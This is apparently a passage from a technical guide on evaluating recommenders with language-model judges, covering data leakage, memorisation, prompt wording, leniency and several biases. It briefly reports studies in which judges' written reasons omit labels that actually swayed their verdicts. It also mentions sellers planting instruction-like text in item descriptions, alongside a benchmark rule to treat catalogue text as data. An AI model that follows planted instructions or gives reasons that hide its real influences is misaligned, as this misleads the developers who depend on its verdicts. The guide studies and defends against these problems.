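Sorting each user's events by date can still let later information leak into the test. Penha and colleagues warn that the usual procedure gives each user a separate cut-off, so a recommender can learn from one person's choices in 2020 and be tested on another's choices in 2015. A judge can also be shown later information through facts about the item, such as a rating count that includes later ratings. In Penha and colleagues' own test, every new assessment came after all the ratings in the histories. They did not measure how much a leak would inflate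 a judge's agreement with users.

### Datasets the model may have memorised

Test answers can also reach the judge through its training data, where the developer can't remove them. In *Do LLMs Memorize Recommendation Datasets?*, Di Palma, Merra and colleagues (2025) tested for this with MovieLens-1M, an older public collection of a million film ratings. They gave models a film's ID in the dataset and asked for its title. GPT-4o returned the exact title for 81% of the 3,883 films. Given a user's ID, it returned the correct gender, age group, occupation and postcode for 17% of users, and it correctly continued 9% of the recorded sequences of films.

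They then asked the models to recommend films. GPT-4o's first suggestion was one of the user's hidden films in 28% of cases, compared with 4% for the best conventional recommender. Models that had memorised more of the dataset generally recommended better than others in the same family. Memorisation may explain part of this, but those models also tend to be larger and more capable. An exception was Llama 3.3 70B, which recovered about half as many titles as Llama 3.1 405B but recommended better.

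It does no harm if the model has memorized film titles, since a judge needs to recognize the films. A test becomes worthless if the model recalls what particular users watched or how they rated it, but the evidence for this kind of recall is less consistent. In *Exploring Approaches for Detecting Memorization of Recommender System Data*, Colacicco, Guida and colleagues (2026) searched automatically for better prompts on two small Llama models. They recovered up to 26% of the titles, where the earlier hand-written prompts had recovered less than 3%. They recovered less than 0.1% of the user records and ratings, whereas Di Palma and colleagues had reported between 6% and 13% for the same two models. A judge's prompt also normally omits the user's number, so the list of films alone would have to trigger any recall.

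Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Leakage Trap*, measured how a recommender's performance changes when its model is known to have seen the answers. They trained the open model Vicuna-7B on a tenth of MovieLens-1M, including some of the test data, and built a recommender on it. ROC-AUC rose by 29% to 0.96 for user-film pairs the model had seen, but by only 2.6% to 0.76 for unseen pairs. On a collection of book ratings, the increases were 11% and 1%. They tested recommenders rather than judges and leaked the data deliberately, so the results show how much leakage can inflate scores but not how often it occurs.

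A developer can reduce the risk by using labels that are unlikely to be in the model's training data. Penha and colleagues consider their film assessments fairly safe because the collection appeared only in 2025 and researchers must apply for access. A company's private logs are safer still, as long as nobody has used them to train the judge.

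## How wording and reasoning change the verdict

The prompt's wording sets a cut-off for how much evidence of fit the judge needs to answer yes, so the same history and item can get a yes under one prompt and a no under another. Four finished crime series are enough for a yes when the judge is asked whether the Icelandic drama *could fit* the user, but the user's recent turn to documentaries is enough for a no when the judge is asked whether the drama is a *perfect match*.

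### The cut-off hidden in the prompt

In the invented set of 200 pairs, the judge approved 108 of the 120 plausible items and 24 of the 80 implausible ones. Under a stricter prompt, it might approve 84 of the plausible items and 8 of the implausible ones. Its sensitivity would fall from 0.90 to 0.70 and its specificity would rise from 0.70 to 0.90. Youden's J, which measures how well the judge separates good pairs from bad ones, would stay at 0.60, but the share of yes verdicts would drop from 66% to 46%. A developer who changed the prompt between testing two recommenders could mistake that drop for evidence that the second recommender was worse.

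*Judging the Judges* (2024) offers a simple model of this. It assumes that a judge decides a share *p* of cases correctly and answers yes to the rest at a fixed rate *d*, whatever the truth. It follows that

sensitivity = p + (1 − p) × d

specificity = p + (1 − p) × (1 − d)

Sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 equals *p*, so *p* is Youden's J. Both versions of the invented judge have a *p* of 0.60, but the stricter prompt lowers *d* from 0.75 to 0.25. Real judges don't guess at a fixed rate, since they make more mistakes on near misses than on absurd items. But the model separates *d*, which stricter wording mainly changes, from *p*, which better information about the user might improve.

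In their reject-by-default prompt, Que and colleagues also asked for a perfect match and warned that "most recommendations are mediocre". When they removed the default, the judge approved more doubtful items. *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* measured a false positive rate of 0.43 for GPT-5.4, then added one sentence to the prompt asking for conservative judgments. Cohen's kappa with the human majority rose from 0.40 to 0.48, but with only 43 labelled cases, about two changed verdicts could account for the gain.

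Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) ran a larger test in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* They had ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, judge whether 600 answers to difficult exam questions were correct, with the verified answer in the prompt. The judges were right 96.5% of the time on average. More detail in the prompt barely changed their accuracy, but it changed the kind of errors they made. With a bare instruction, 81.3% of the errors were wrong answers judged correct. With a long prompt that contained detailed rules, a step-by-step procedure and examples, this share was 52.4%, and it fell for nine of the ten models.

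Unlike an exam answer, a recommendation can't be checked against a key, so the hardest cases in this test are the most relevant. On 47 answers that divided the judges, changing the amount of detail in the prompt reversed 17.5% of verdicts, compared with 2.5% over the whole set. Switching to another model reversed 36.5%. Replacing the judge with a newer model will therefore probably move the cut-off, even if the prompt stays the same.

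The long prompt combined several changes, so we can't tell from the exam test how much the examples contributed. The same models also rated how toxic sentences were. In that task, three examples and some extra instructions raised agreement with people only from 0.910 to 0.916, where 1 is perfect. The longest prompt, which also described each point on the rating scale, reached 0.941.

The choice of examples can matter too. Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026), in *LLMs as Assessors*, had GPT-4.1-mini mark the passages in Wikipedia articles that were relevant to a query. With one set of six examples, it found 81% of the text that human assessors had marked, and 58% of its markings were right. With another set, it found 67%, and 61% of its markings were right. Changing the examples shifted the cut-off even though the instructions stayed the same. For a recommendation judge, examples of obvious matches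 and mismatches don't show where the boundary lies, so it makes sense to include a few borderline pairs with their reference labels.

### Reason first, or verdict first

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it, so a reason can influence the verdict only if it comes first. When Que and colleagues dropped their rule that the judge give its reason first on their clothing data, the tau between the judge's ranking of recommenders and the true ranking, measured by NDCG on lists of five, fell from 0.57 to 0.43. There were so few recommenders that two swaps in the ranking would produce that drop.

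Many newer models reason internally before they write an answer, so the order of the visible fields probably matters less for them. Vaugrante and Hagendorff also compared low and medium reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers. Changing the setting affected neither accuracy nor the balance between wrong yeses and wrong noes. They did not test the models with reasoning switched off.

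### Two labels or a graded scale

A developer can ask the model for a grade instead of a yes or no, then decide which grades count as a yes. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, compared the two methods using four small open models as judges of search results that human assessors had graded from 0 to 3. With two labels, the models rated between 19% and 45% of passages too high and between 2% and 11% too low. With four grades, the models agreed less with people. For example, Qwen-3-8B's kappa fell from 0.42 to 0.22 on one of the two test sets. But four grades give more opportunities to disagree, so the lower kappa alone is not a reason to prefer two labels.

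Yu and colleagues then converted the grades to yes or no, counting only 2 and 3 as a yes. This produced fewer incorrect yeses than asking the yes-or-no question directly. The models had often given irrelevant passages a middling grade but seldom the top one, so a scale gave them a way to mark a match as weak. Grading and then applying a cut-off is therefore a reasonable alternative to a strict yes-or-no prompt. The model's stated probability of yes is a poor substitute for a grade, because these judges were over 95% confident even when they were wrong.

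Scales have wording problems too. In the toxicity task, a scale from -3 to 3 inflated ratings by an average of 0.31 points, measured after conversion to a 1-to-7 scale. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that the models took 0 to mean "neutral" rather than the midpoint. Longer prompts that spelled out what each score meant reduced the problem.

### Why judges lean towards yes

The clearest measurements of leniency come from work outside recommendation. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models judge feedback that language models had written on 366 faulty student programs. Most judges approved over 96% of the valid comments but rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. This weakness was hard to see in overall accuracy because only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid.

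Saha and colleagues also asked for yes-or-no verdicts on whole Wikipedia articles. Their irrelevant articles came from search engine results, so many looked relevant. Llama 3.1 8B accepted most of these, while two small OpenAI models were much stricter. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a language model judged GPT-4o's answers to legal questions against official answers and was stricter than the human raters. The table gives the error rates from all three studies. For Saha and colleagues, it uses the older of their two collections and the irrelevant articles that ranked highest.

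| Task and judge | Sensitivity | Specificity | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code feedback, most of the 14 models | above 0.96 | below 0.25 | below 0.25 |
| Code feedback, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| Wikipedia articles, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Wikipedia articles, GPT-4.1-mini | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.39 |
| Wikipedia articles, GPT-4o-mini | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| Legal answers, with the official answer | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.82 |

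Model judges are often too lenient, but not always. *OSReward* (2026) tested newer models as judges of whether a software agent had completed a task on a computer. Wrongful yeses outnumbered wrongful noes by three to one overall and by about two to one for the strongest judges, but a few judges, including GPT-5.2, made more wrongful noes than wrongful yeses. In *SLMJury* (2026), 60% to 65% of the errors of the three best small judges were wrongful yeses. These ratios, like other measures of leniency, depend on the share of bad cases in the test. For recommendation, *Prompt Optimization for User Simulation in Conversational Recommender Systems* (2026) cites several studies in which models simulating users accepted an unrealistically high share of suggestions.

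One likely cause is that the judge's input contains little evidence against an item. In *OSReward*, the judges relied far more on the agent's account than on the screenshots, so they missed failed runs that ended with a claim of success. A recommendation judge's input pairs an item description, probably written to attract viewers, with a history made up mostly of things the user chose.

Recommenders also pick items that have something in common with what the user liked, so they produce many near misses, which are hard to reject. Llama 3.1 8B rejected 30% of the irrelevant articles among the top 100 search results and 48% of those ranked between 700 and 800. Shared vocabulary explains little of this, since the correlation between the model's probability of yes and the word overlap with the query was about 0.26.

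A third possibility is that models tend to say yes regardless of the question. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) found that models of that time tended to agree both with statements about themselves and with the opposite statements, which people on average did not do. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested five later models for the same tendency, using questions about legal texts. In English, Llama 3.1 8B rejected the first option 14% of the time when the question named two options, and 41% of the time when the question asked for a yes or no to that option. The other four models also rejected it more often when asked for a yes or no.

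A consistent model should give opposite answers to "Do you agree?" and "Do you disagree?", so half of its answers to the two questions together should be yes. In Braun's published counts, four of the five models answered yes 60% to 65% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 49% of the time. These counts don't support Braun's conclusion that the models lean towards "no" whether it means agreement or disagreement. There may be a modest lean towards yes, but it is probably too small to explain why most judges in the code study accepted three-quarters of the invalid comments.

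### Arguments for both outcomes at Netflix

Ziabari and colleagues add another explanation, specific to recommendation. A viewing history can be interpreted in more than one way, and a model without data on what users do next has no basis for choosing between the interpretations. The task was to predict whether a user would play something from a row of titles on the Netflix homepage. When a user played a title, the researchers labelled its row "play" and every row above it "skip", assuming the user had seen those rows while scrolling down. Netflix's recommender had selected all the rows for that user, so even the skipped ones generally suited the user's tastes.

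In the test described earlier, an unnamed model argued for both outcomes, and in 960 cases both arguments were factually sound. Ziabari and colleagues found that 916 of these cases fit at least one of four familiar trade-offs in recommendation.

- **Recent or lasting tastes.** The user who skipped the romantic comedies, mentioned earlier, is an example.
- **The whole range of tastes or one part of it.** A user had watched fantasy, drama and romance as well as action and thrillers. The argument for a play cited a title that the user had watched almost to the end, as a sign of interest in fantasy and drama. The argument for a skip emphasised action and found the row too dark in tone. The user played something.
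- **Popular titles or a particular niche.** A user liked well-known animated franchises, and the row contained children's titles. One argument treated this as a match, while the other called a popular title in the row too gentle for someone who prefers humour and adventure. The user skipped the row.
- **New interests or familiar ones.** A fan of comedy and action had also watched documentaries and thrillers, which could show a willingness to explore. But the same user tended to avoid long, intense or dark films. The user played something.

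Ziabari and colleagues infer that an untrained judge has no principled way to settle these trade-offs. But a model that can argue whichever side it is given may still choose well when it is not assigned a side. A person who predicts other people's choices well could also write a fair case for the wrong answer. A direct test would be to let the model that wrote the arguments choose freely, repeat the question in different words, and count how often its verdict changed and how often it matched the user's action. Ziabari and colleagues do not report such a test.

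The four trade-offs are also broad enough to cover most disagreements about taste, so the 95% fit is less striking than it sounds. Some of the ambiguity comes from the label, because a user who scrolled past a suitable row may have been looking for a particular film, which the history would not show.

### How the prompt changed the predictions

The evidence on free verdicts comes from a different model, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. Ziabari and colleagues ran it with ten prompts on a set with equal numbers of plays and skips, so a judge without a lean would predict one play for every skip. They scored it by *macro-F1*. For each outcome, F1 combines *precision*, the share of predictions of that outcome that are right, with *recall*, the share of its actual cases that the judge finds:

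F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for plays and the F1 for skips. A program that always predicts a play scores 0.67 on plays and 0 on skips, so its macro-F1 is 0.33.

| What the prompt asked for | Plays predicted per skip | Change in macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no: will the user play something? | 3.01 | (baseline) |
| Yes or no: will the user skip? | 20.08 | -26.8% |
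| A brief analysis, then play or skip | 0.79 | +4.2% |
| The same, with the question about skipping | 0.34 | -7.4% |
| Signals for skipping and for playing, then a result | 0.90 | +0.8% |
| Evidence from the history, then yes if a play is at least 80% likely | 24.20 | -25.9% |
| An analysis of viewing habits over time | 34.23 | -28.8% |

Three other structured prompts gave between 5 and 8 plays per skip.

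The inverted question helps to rule out a simple bias toward answering yes. When asked whether the user would play something, the model answered yes about 75% of the time. With such a bias, it would also have mostly answered yes when asked whether the user would skip. Instead it answered no, predicting a play, 95% of the time. Ziabari and colleagues suggest that predicting whether a user will skip a whole row is a harder task. When the model reasoned first, however, the inverted question produced more predicted skips rather than fewer, so a developer who inverts the question to correct a bias can't know in advance which way the predictions will shift.

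The prompt that asked for evidence told the model to answer yes only if a play was at least 80% likely, yet it made the model far more lenient. One plausible reason is that it asked for signals linking the user's history to the row, and listing several links made the model more likely to answer yes. The prompt that asked for signals both for and against came close to balance. A stated threshold therefore doesn't guarantee a strict judge, and asking only for supporting evidence may cancel the threshold's effect.

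Ziabari and colleagues publish only relative changes in macro-F1, but the actual scores can be estimated from the table. On a balanced set, a judge that predicts 34 plays per skip must have a macro-F1 between 0.32 and 0.39, however accurate its few skip predictions are. That is 28.8% below the baseline, so the baseline was between about 0.45 and 0.55. Random guessing gives 0.50, so Llama 3.1 8B was close to guessing when asked the simple question. This is stronger evidence of an unreliable verdict than the paired arguments. This evidence comes from one small model and a difficult label, and a current model might do better on the same rows.

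### Training a judge on what users did

Because no prompt came close to Netflix's existing evaluation model, Ziabari and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on logged behaviour using two methods. *Supervised fine-tuning* adjusts a model to reproduce the right output for each example. *Direct preference optimisation* uses pairs of outputs for the same input and adjusts the model to make the better one more probable relative to the worse one.

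For the version that reasons first, a larger model wrote one argument for a play and one for a skip in every case. Fine-tuning used only the argument that matched what the user had done. Preference optimisation used both, with the matching argument as the better output. For the version that answers directly, the training outputs were only the words for the two outcomes.

The table shows the change in macro-F1 relative to the untrained model with the simple question, followed by the number of plays predicted per skip. Each model was tested with the type of prompt it was trained on.

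| Training | Direct answer | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| None | baseline (3.01) | +4.2% (0.79) |
| Fine-tuning | +12.2% (1.79) | +11.4% (1.61) |
| Preference optimisation | +28.4% (0.70) | +23.6% (1.18) |
| Fine-tuning, then preference optimisation | +30.6% (0.78) | +32.19% (1.05) |

The best judge had almost no lean toward yes or no. Its macro-F1 was between 0.60 and 0.73, by the same estimate as before. It performed within 0.1% of Netflix's existing evaluation model, a neural network that relies on many hand-built features. Its advantage is therefore that it is easier to maintain and its output is readable, rather than that it is more accurate.

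The judge trained only to answer "play" or "skip" did nearly as well as the one trained on arguments, so most of the improvement must have come from learning what users do rather than from the reasoning. A model fine-tuned on arguments but then made to answer directly scored 15.8% below the untrained baseline and predicted 10.7 plays for every skip.

Training also changes what a yes means. This judge predicts whether a user will play something from a row, rather than whether the row fits their taste. It learned from rows that Netflix's current recommender had shown. A new recommender might propose titles the old one never showed, and the study did not test the judge on those. The training set was also balanced between rows users played from and rows they skipped, but users skip many rows for each one they play from. The judge's share of yes verdicts will therefore probably overstate how often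 users play something, even if it ranks rows well.

### Whether a written reason explains the verdict

A model can cite accurate evidence from a user's history for a verdict that something else determined. If it writes "the user finishes Nordic crime series" next to a yes, a developer will naturally assume that the crime series led to the yes. The raters who checked such reasons for Que and colleagues confirmed only that the cited evidence was in the user's history.

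*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) tested for influences that models don't mention in their reasons. Six models chose the better of two texts and gave a short reason. The researchers added made-up labels, for example dating one text to 1950 and the other to 2025, then swapped them. GPT-4o chose the first of two factual answers 30 percentage points more often when that answer had the newer date. The difference was 71 points for Claude 3 Haiku when it judged stories. Neither model mentioned the dates in any of its reasons. Qwen3-235B mentioned them in 57% of its reasons for factual answers but only 5% for stories, although the dates influenced its choices about equally in both.

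These models are older, and the output format made them give the choice before the reason, so the reason could only justify a choice already made. A short reason also can't list every influence, but it is misleading if it omits one strong enough to change most verdicts.

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, ran a similar test with summaries, using labels that named the right source, the wrong source or an irrelevant badge. Even when the verdict stayed the same, the labels substantially affected the judges' explanations. As a remedy, they had the judge first write notes on each criterion with quotations from the source, then score the summaries from those notes, which it could no longer edit, and finally rank the summaries. This made verdicts and explanations markedly more stable than asking for a choice directly. A recommendation judge could likewise note evidence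 for and against an item before scoring it, although its selection of evidence may already be one-sided.

Saha and colleagues compared the passages that models gave as their reasons with the passages that human assessors had marked. Even on relevant articles, Llama 3.1 8B marked more than half of the text in 81% of cases in the older collection, which does little to narrow down the reason. GPT-4.1-mini was more selective, but even in its best result, about 38% of the text it marked in that collection was text the assessors had not marked. Agreement with the assessors shows that a reason is sensible, but not that the model's verdict depended on it.

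A developer can test whether the verdict depends on the reasons the judge gives by editing the user's history. If the judge cites the four Nordic crime series as its reason for approving the Icelandic drama, the developer removes them and asks again, then restores them and removes four programmes the judge did not cite. One pair of tests proves little, because the glacier documentary, which is still in the history, might be enough for a yes by itself. But over a few hundred pairs, removing the cited evidence should change the verdict much more often than removing other evidence. If it doesn't, the reasons are not a reliable guide to what the verdicts depend on.

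## Biases toward position, length, the model's own output and popular items

Removing evidence from a user's history tests whether the judge's verdict depends on that evidence, as it should. The opposite test keeps the user and the item the same and changes something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the answer options or the length of the item's description. If the verdicts shift in one direction, the judge has a *bias* toward that feature. A bias does more harm when one recommender's items have more of the favoured feature than another's, since a bias that affects all recommenders equally may leave their ranking unchanged.

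### The order of options, events and candidates

A language model's answer can depend on where text appears in the prompt as well as on what the text says. The classic test in pairwise judging is to show the model two options, then swap their order and ask again. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) ran every comparison in both orders and counted it as a tie if the two orders produced different winners.

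A judge that assesses a single item has no second item to swap, but its prompt still presents the answer options and the user's history in some order. A developer who sends several candidates together to save money also has to choose an order for them.

*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the position of an answer option affects how often a model picks it. Six open models scored single texts, such as news summaries and stories, by choosing from a list of scores with descriptions. The researchers rotated the list so that each score appeared equally often in each position. With five options, an unbiased judge would pick each position 20% of the time. The direction of the bias depends on the model. On news summaries, GPT-OSS-20B picked the first position 28% of the time and the last 17%, while Gemma-3-27B picked the first 12% and the last 31%.

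The researchers repeated the test with two options, the version closest to a yes-or-no verdict. In this version, their measure of bias, Cramér's V, equals the change in the share of texts that receive the better score when the two options swap places. That share changed by an average of about 17 percentage points for the two Gemma models, 10 for two Qwen3.5 models, and 3 to 5 for the two GPT-OSS models. The options were descriptions rather than the words "yes" and "no", and the researchers had switched off Qwen's reasoning, so a current judge may be less affected by the order of the options.

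Telling the models to ignore the order made almost no difference. Adding a worked example at each end of the scale reduced the bias by about a third. Averaging over several random orders was more useful. For the judges that benefited, three orders improved agreement with people about two-thirds as much as ten did. A yes-or-no judge needs only two calls per pair, one with each label first. The developer needs to decide in advance whether to count a pair as a no or as half a yes if the two verdicts differ.

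When a prompt asks for several scores at once, the order of the criteria can also affect the scores. Xu and colleagues found that moving a criterion up or down the list changed its average score by as much as 0.8 points on a five-point scale.

The effect of the order of a user's history is harder to test, because the order carries real information about which tastes are recent. *Reasoning to Rank* (2026) shuffled the histories of video-game customers before passing them to a recommender built on a language model. The average quality of its rankings hardly changed, but the results varied much more than those of two older recommenders, and chronological order was not always the best. A cleaner test for a judge is to date every event, then list the events from oldest to newest in one prompt and from newest to oldest in another. Both prompts contain the same information, so the verdicts should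 match. If they don't, using one order for every recommender keeps the comparison fair, although it doesn't show which verdicts are right.

### Several candidates in one prompt

Sending twenty candidates with one copy of the user's history uses far fewer tokens than sending the history twenty times, but the candidates can then affect one another's verdicts. Bito, Ren and He (2026, *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*) had three small models rank 25 films or books for a user, with the candidates presented in 20 random orders. The rankings of the same candidates agreed at a tau of only 0.58 to 0.70, where 1 means identical rankings.

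They compared three remedies. Combining the rankings from three shuffled orders raised tau to between 0.72 and 0.80. Choosing the best candidate, removing it, reshuffling the others and repeating raised tau to between 0.76 and 0.83, but took 25 model calls in a row. The third method estimated how much each position helped or hurt an item and corrected for it. Its top five included an item the user had actually chosen more often than the other methods' did, but its tau was below 0.13, which shows that a correction that balances positions on average can still leave individual rankings unstable.

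Position affects yes-or-no verdicts too. In *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026), three models accepted or rejected the same 30 research proposals in 200 random orders, with all 30 in one prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of the proposals that followed a rejection and 66.6% of those that followed an acceptance. Up to 3.4 points of this gap would appear even if the verdicts did not influence one another, because once the judge has accepted one proposal, the other 29 include one fewer that it would accept. The remaining 3 points or more suggest that the judge tends to alternate between accepting and rejecting. GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed a similar pattern.

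People also avoid long runs of the same decision, according to research cited in *Judged in Company* (2026), a study of how batching makes verdicts depend on other items. A judge with this tendency would penalise a good list of recommendations. If a developer sends each recommender's items as a separate batch, a suitable film in the better recommender's batch is more likely to follow another suitable film, so the judge would be more likely to reject it.

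Putting several questions about one answer into a single prompt can also change the balance of errors. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), this raised Qwen2.5-3B's sensitivity and lowered its specificity, which made it more lenient, while GPT-OSS-20B changed less.

The simplest remedy is to put one item in each prompt, though the model must then process the user's history each time. *Judged in Company* also describes techniques that let the model judge each item in a shared prompt using only the shared text and that item's own text, but these require control over how the model runs. A developer who has to use batches can at least mix the items from all the recommenders at random, so that no recommender's items appear only alongside each other.

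### Longer descriptions and attached explanations

A longer item description can raise the judge's approval rate because it contains more details to match with the user's history. Some of those matches are good evidence, so the increase is not always a mistake. Length bias is the part of the increase that occurs without any new evidence.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from doctors, then score and rank all eight answers to each question. Answers twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher and scored 0.59 points higher on a scale from 0 to 5, after the researchers adjusted for each answer's author and position. Part of this may be deserved, because completeness was one of the five criteria and longer answers are often more complete. An experiment they cite by Alvarez-Arenas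 and colleagues (2026) gives clearer evidence of bias, because long medical answers still scored highly when paired with unrelated questions.

Judging one item at a time doesn't remove the bias toward length, since extra words can still push an item over the cut-off. The bias can also distort comparisons between recommenders. A famous film may have a full page of description and an obscure one two lines, so the judge gets more text to read from a recommender that favours famous films.

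To measure length bias, a developer can vary only the item's description. In the invented results below, the judge assesses 100 plausible and 100 implausible pairs three times, once with each version of the description. The first version is the original, the second repeats the same facts in twice as many words, and the third is as long as the second but adds new facts.

| Description | Yes to plausible pairs | Yes to implausible pairs | Youden's J |
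|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80 | 30 | 0.50 |
| Same facts, twice the words | 88 | 41 | 0.47 |
| New facts, twice the words | 90 | 28 | 0.62 |

Repetition raises approval for both kinds of pair and makes the judge slightly worse at telling them apart, while new facts make it better at this. The developer should also run the original descriptions twice to learn how many verdicts change with an identical prompt.

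Explanations need a separate test because one such as "chosen because you finished four Nordic crime series" gives the judge an argument for saying yes, and the Netflix experiment showed that a model can usually write an accurate argument for either outcome. The developer can compare verdicts with the explanation, without it, and with an explanation written for a different user. If the other user's explanation raises approval as much as the right one, the judge is responding to the presence of an argument rather than its content.

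Aouali and colleagues removed the shopping agent's explanations before judging and cut each product description to 300 characters. A character limit is easy to apply, but it may remove the one detail that makes an item unsuitable. Giving every item the same fields, such as genre, plot, cast and running time, loses less information. A language model could instead rewrite all the descriptions to one length, but it might add errors, and the judge would then read text in a model's own style.

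### Judges that favour their own writing

*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to rate its own output higher than it deserves. Counting how often a judge prefers its own answers doesn't measure this, because those answers may be better. In the medical test, Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of the competing answers, but the other judges also placed its answers first overall. To account for answer quality, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares the judge's score for its own answer with a trusted reference score for the same answer.

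Ansari and colleagues instead kept the answer fixed and changed the judge, comparing the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank from the other seven judges. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places out of a possible seven. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen3.8-27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Judges also ranked answers from their own model family 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did, although that average includes each model's own answers. Because the doctors' review was unfinished, these gaps show disagreement with other models rather than with medical experts.

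The judges did not know who wrote each answer. When the researchers repeated 200 of the questions with the names visible, the gap fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15, so hiding names does not remove the bias. One theory is that models favour text that is predictable to them, but Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference was only weakly linked to predictability. It was more closely linked to a model's ability to recognise its own output and to the length of that output.

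They also provide the closest evidence on yes-or-no judging. Twelve models checked one output at a time against one criterion at a time. A program could verify many of the criteria, such as a ban on commas. For each judge, the researchers calculated the share of truly failed criteria that it wrongly marked as met (1 minus specificity). They divided this share for the judge's own outputs by the share for unrelated models' outputs, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

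For instructions such as the ban on commas, the ratios ranged from 0.98 to 1.47, and most could be due to chance. For code, they ranged from 0.83 for Qwen 3 235B to 20 for GPT-5. A ratio of 20 is possible only if the judge wrongly passes at most 5% of the failures in other models' code, so a judge that is very good in general can still judge its own code poorly. Self-preference was much stronger when the same kind of judge compared two outputs, so judging one output at a time reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

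In *UDA* (2025), which compared judges on a common set of questions, some models rated their own answers lower than other judges did. A developer therefore can't correct for self-preference by subtracting a fixed amount from the scores a model gives its own answers.

A recommendation judge seldom judges its own writing, because film distributors and sellers usually supply the descriptions. A bias toward its own output matters when a model has written the product text or the explanations. If the judge wrote the user's profile, as GPT-4.1 did at Spotify, the profile's style alone doesn't favor any recommender, because all of them are judged against the same profile.

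If model-written text has to stay in the prompt, a panel of judges can reduce self-preference. In the test with checkable instructions, a majority vote of five models from different families was at least as accurate as its members and showed less self-preference, though it still showed some. Including accurate judges mattered more than including many families. A panel can't correct a bias that its members share, such as a preference for longer text.

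### Recommenders built on the judge's own model

A judge can favour a recommender built on the same language model because both misread the user in the same way. Suppose a user has finished four crime series and a glacier documentary, and the model wrongly infers a taste for anything set in the Arctic. The recommender will suggest Arctic cookery shows, and the judge will approve them for the same reason. Removing the recommender's explanations from the judge's input doesn't help, because the shared error is in the choice of items.

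Otero and his co-author Javier Parapar name this as a question for future work, and Penha and colleagues also warn of it. In the benchmark by Aouali and colleagues, GPT-5.6 decided which sets of purchases formed a sensible group, wrote the shopping requests, judged the results and also competed as a shopping agent. As an agent, it found more of the customers' real purchases than any other model in all four product catalogues. That score doesn't use the judge's verdicts, but it counts only sets that GPT-5.6 had already accepted as sensible, which the researchers caution may have helped it.

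To measure the effect, a developer needs reference labels for items from both a recommender built on the judge's model and a conventional one. In a hypothetical case, users approve 60% of the items from each, but the judge approves 78% of the first recommender's items and 66% of the second's, which gives the first a 12-point advantage. If the advantage falls to 9 points when the developer removes all model-written text, about 3 points came from the wording and 9 from the choice of items. A judge from another model family may reduce the remaining advantage, but it is not fully independent, because developers often train models on similar data or on one another's outputs.

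The same circularity arises when a developer tunes any recommender to raise its judge's score. The invented judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70 approves 66% of a recommender's items when 60% are plausible. Tuning can raise the approval rate by finding better items or by finding bad items that the judge mistakes for good ones. If tuning only replaces the implausible items with other implausible items that the judge accepts 80% of the time, the approval rate rises to 86% while the share of plausible items stays at 60%. The specificity measured before tuning no longer applies, so using it to correct the new score would also give a wrong answer.

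Choosing the best of fifty variants by the judge's score has a milder form of this effect, because the winner has probably benefited from the judge's errors. The remedy is to tune on one measure and report another. Aouali and colleagues trained a shopping agent, Qwen3-8B, to raise the score of a separate model that rated whole sets of products, then tested the agent on the purchases of customers it had never seen. The share of those purchases that it found rose from 1.1% to 1.9% for clothing and from 6.1% to 9.0% for musical instruments. Training directly on purchases gave 10.4% for instruments but only 1.3% for clothing. The final test used evidence that the training score could not influence. For a yes-or-no judge, which this scoring model was not, that evidence would be new user labels on the tuned recommender's items.

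Sellers can also tailor item descriptions to a judge. Penha and colleagues cite evidence that text can lead language models to give overly positive relevance labels. A seller could claim that an item suits every taste or include sentences that resemble instructions to the judge. In the shopping benchmark, the judge's prompt included an instruction to treat catalogue text as data rather than commands, which is sensible but does not guarantee protection. A developer can also rerun the judge on a sample of items using only facts from an independent source, and inspect those whose verdict depends on the seller's wording.

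### Popular items

People write far more about famous films than about obscure ones, so a language model has more material in which to find reasons to answer yes for a famous film. Evidence from models acting as recommenders is mixed. *The Mental World of Large Language Models in Recommendation* (2025) compared how often less popular items appeared among the models' right and wrong predictions and concluded that popularity bias remained. *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (2026) cites a film study in which language models had less popularity bias than traditional recommenders.

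The hold-out test already rewards popular choices, so a developer needs to know whether adding a judge's labels reduces or increases that bias. Otero and Parapar tested this on MovieLens 32M and on Goodbooks-10k, a collection of about six million ratings of 10,000 books. They describe 31 recommender runs for each dataset. They also sampled 500 users from each, keeping the usual proportions of light and heavy raters.

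For each user, they pooled the top 100 items from the recommenders. They kept the human rating for any item that had one in the test data, and had Llama 4 Scout rate the rest from a written profile, the raw history or both. They then scored the recommenders twice, first with the human ratings alone and then with the model's ratings added.

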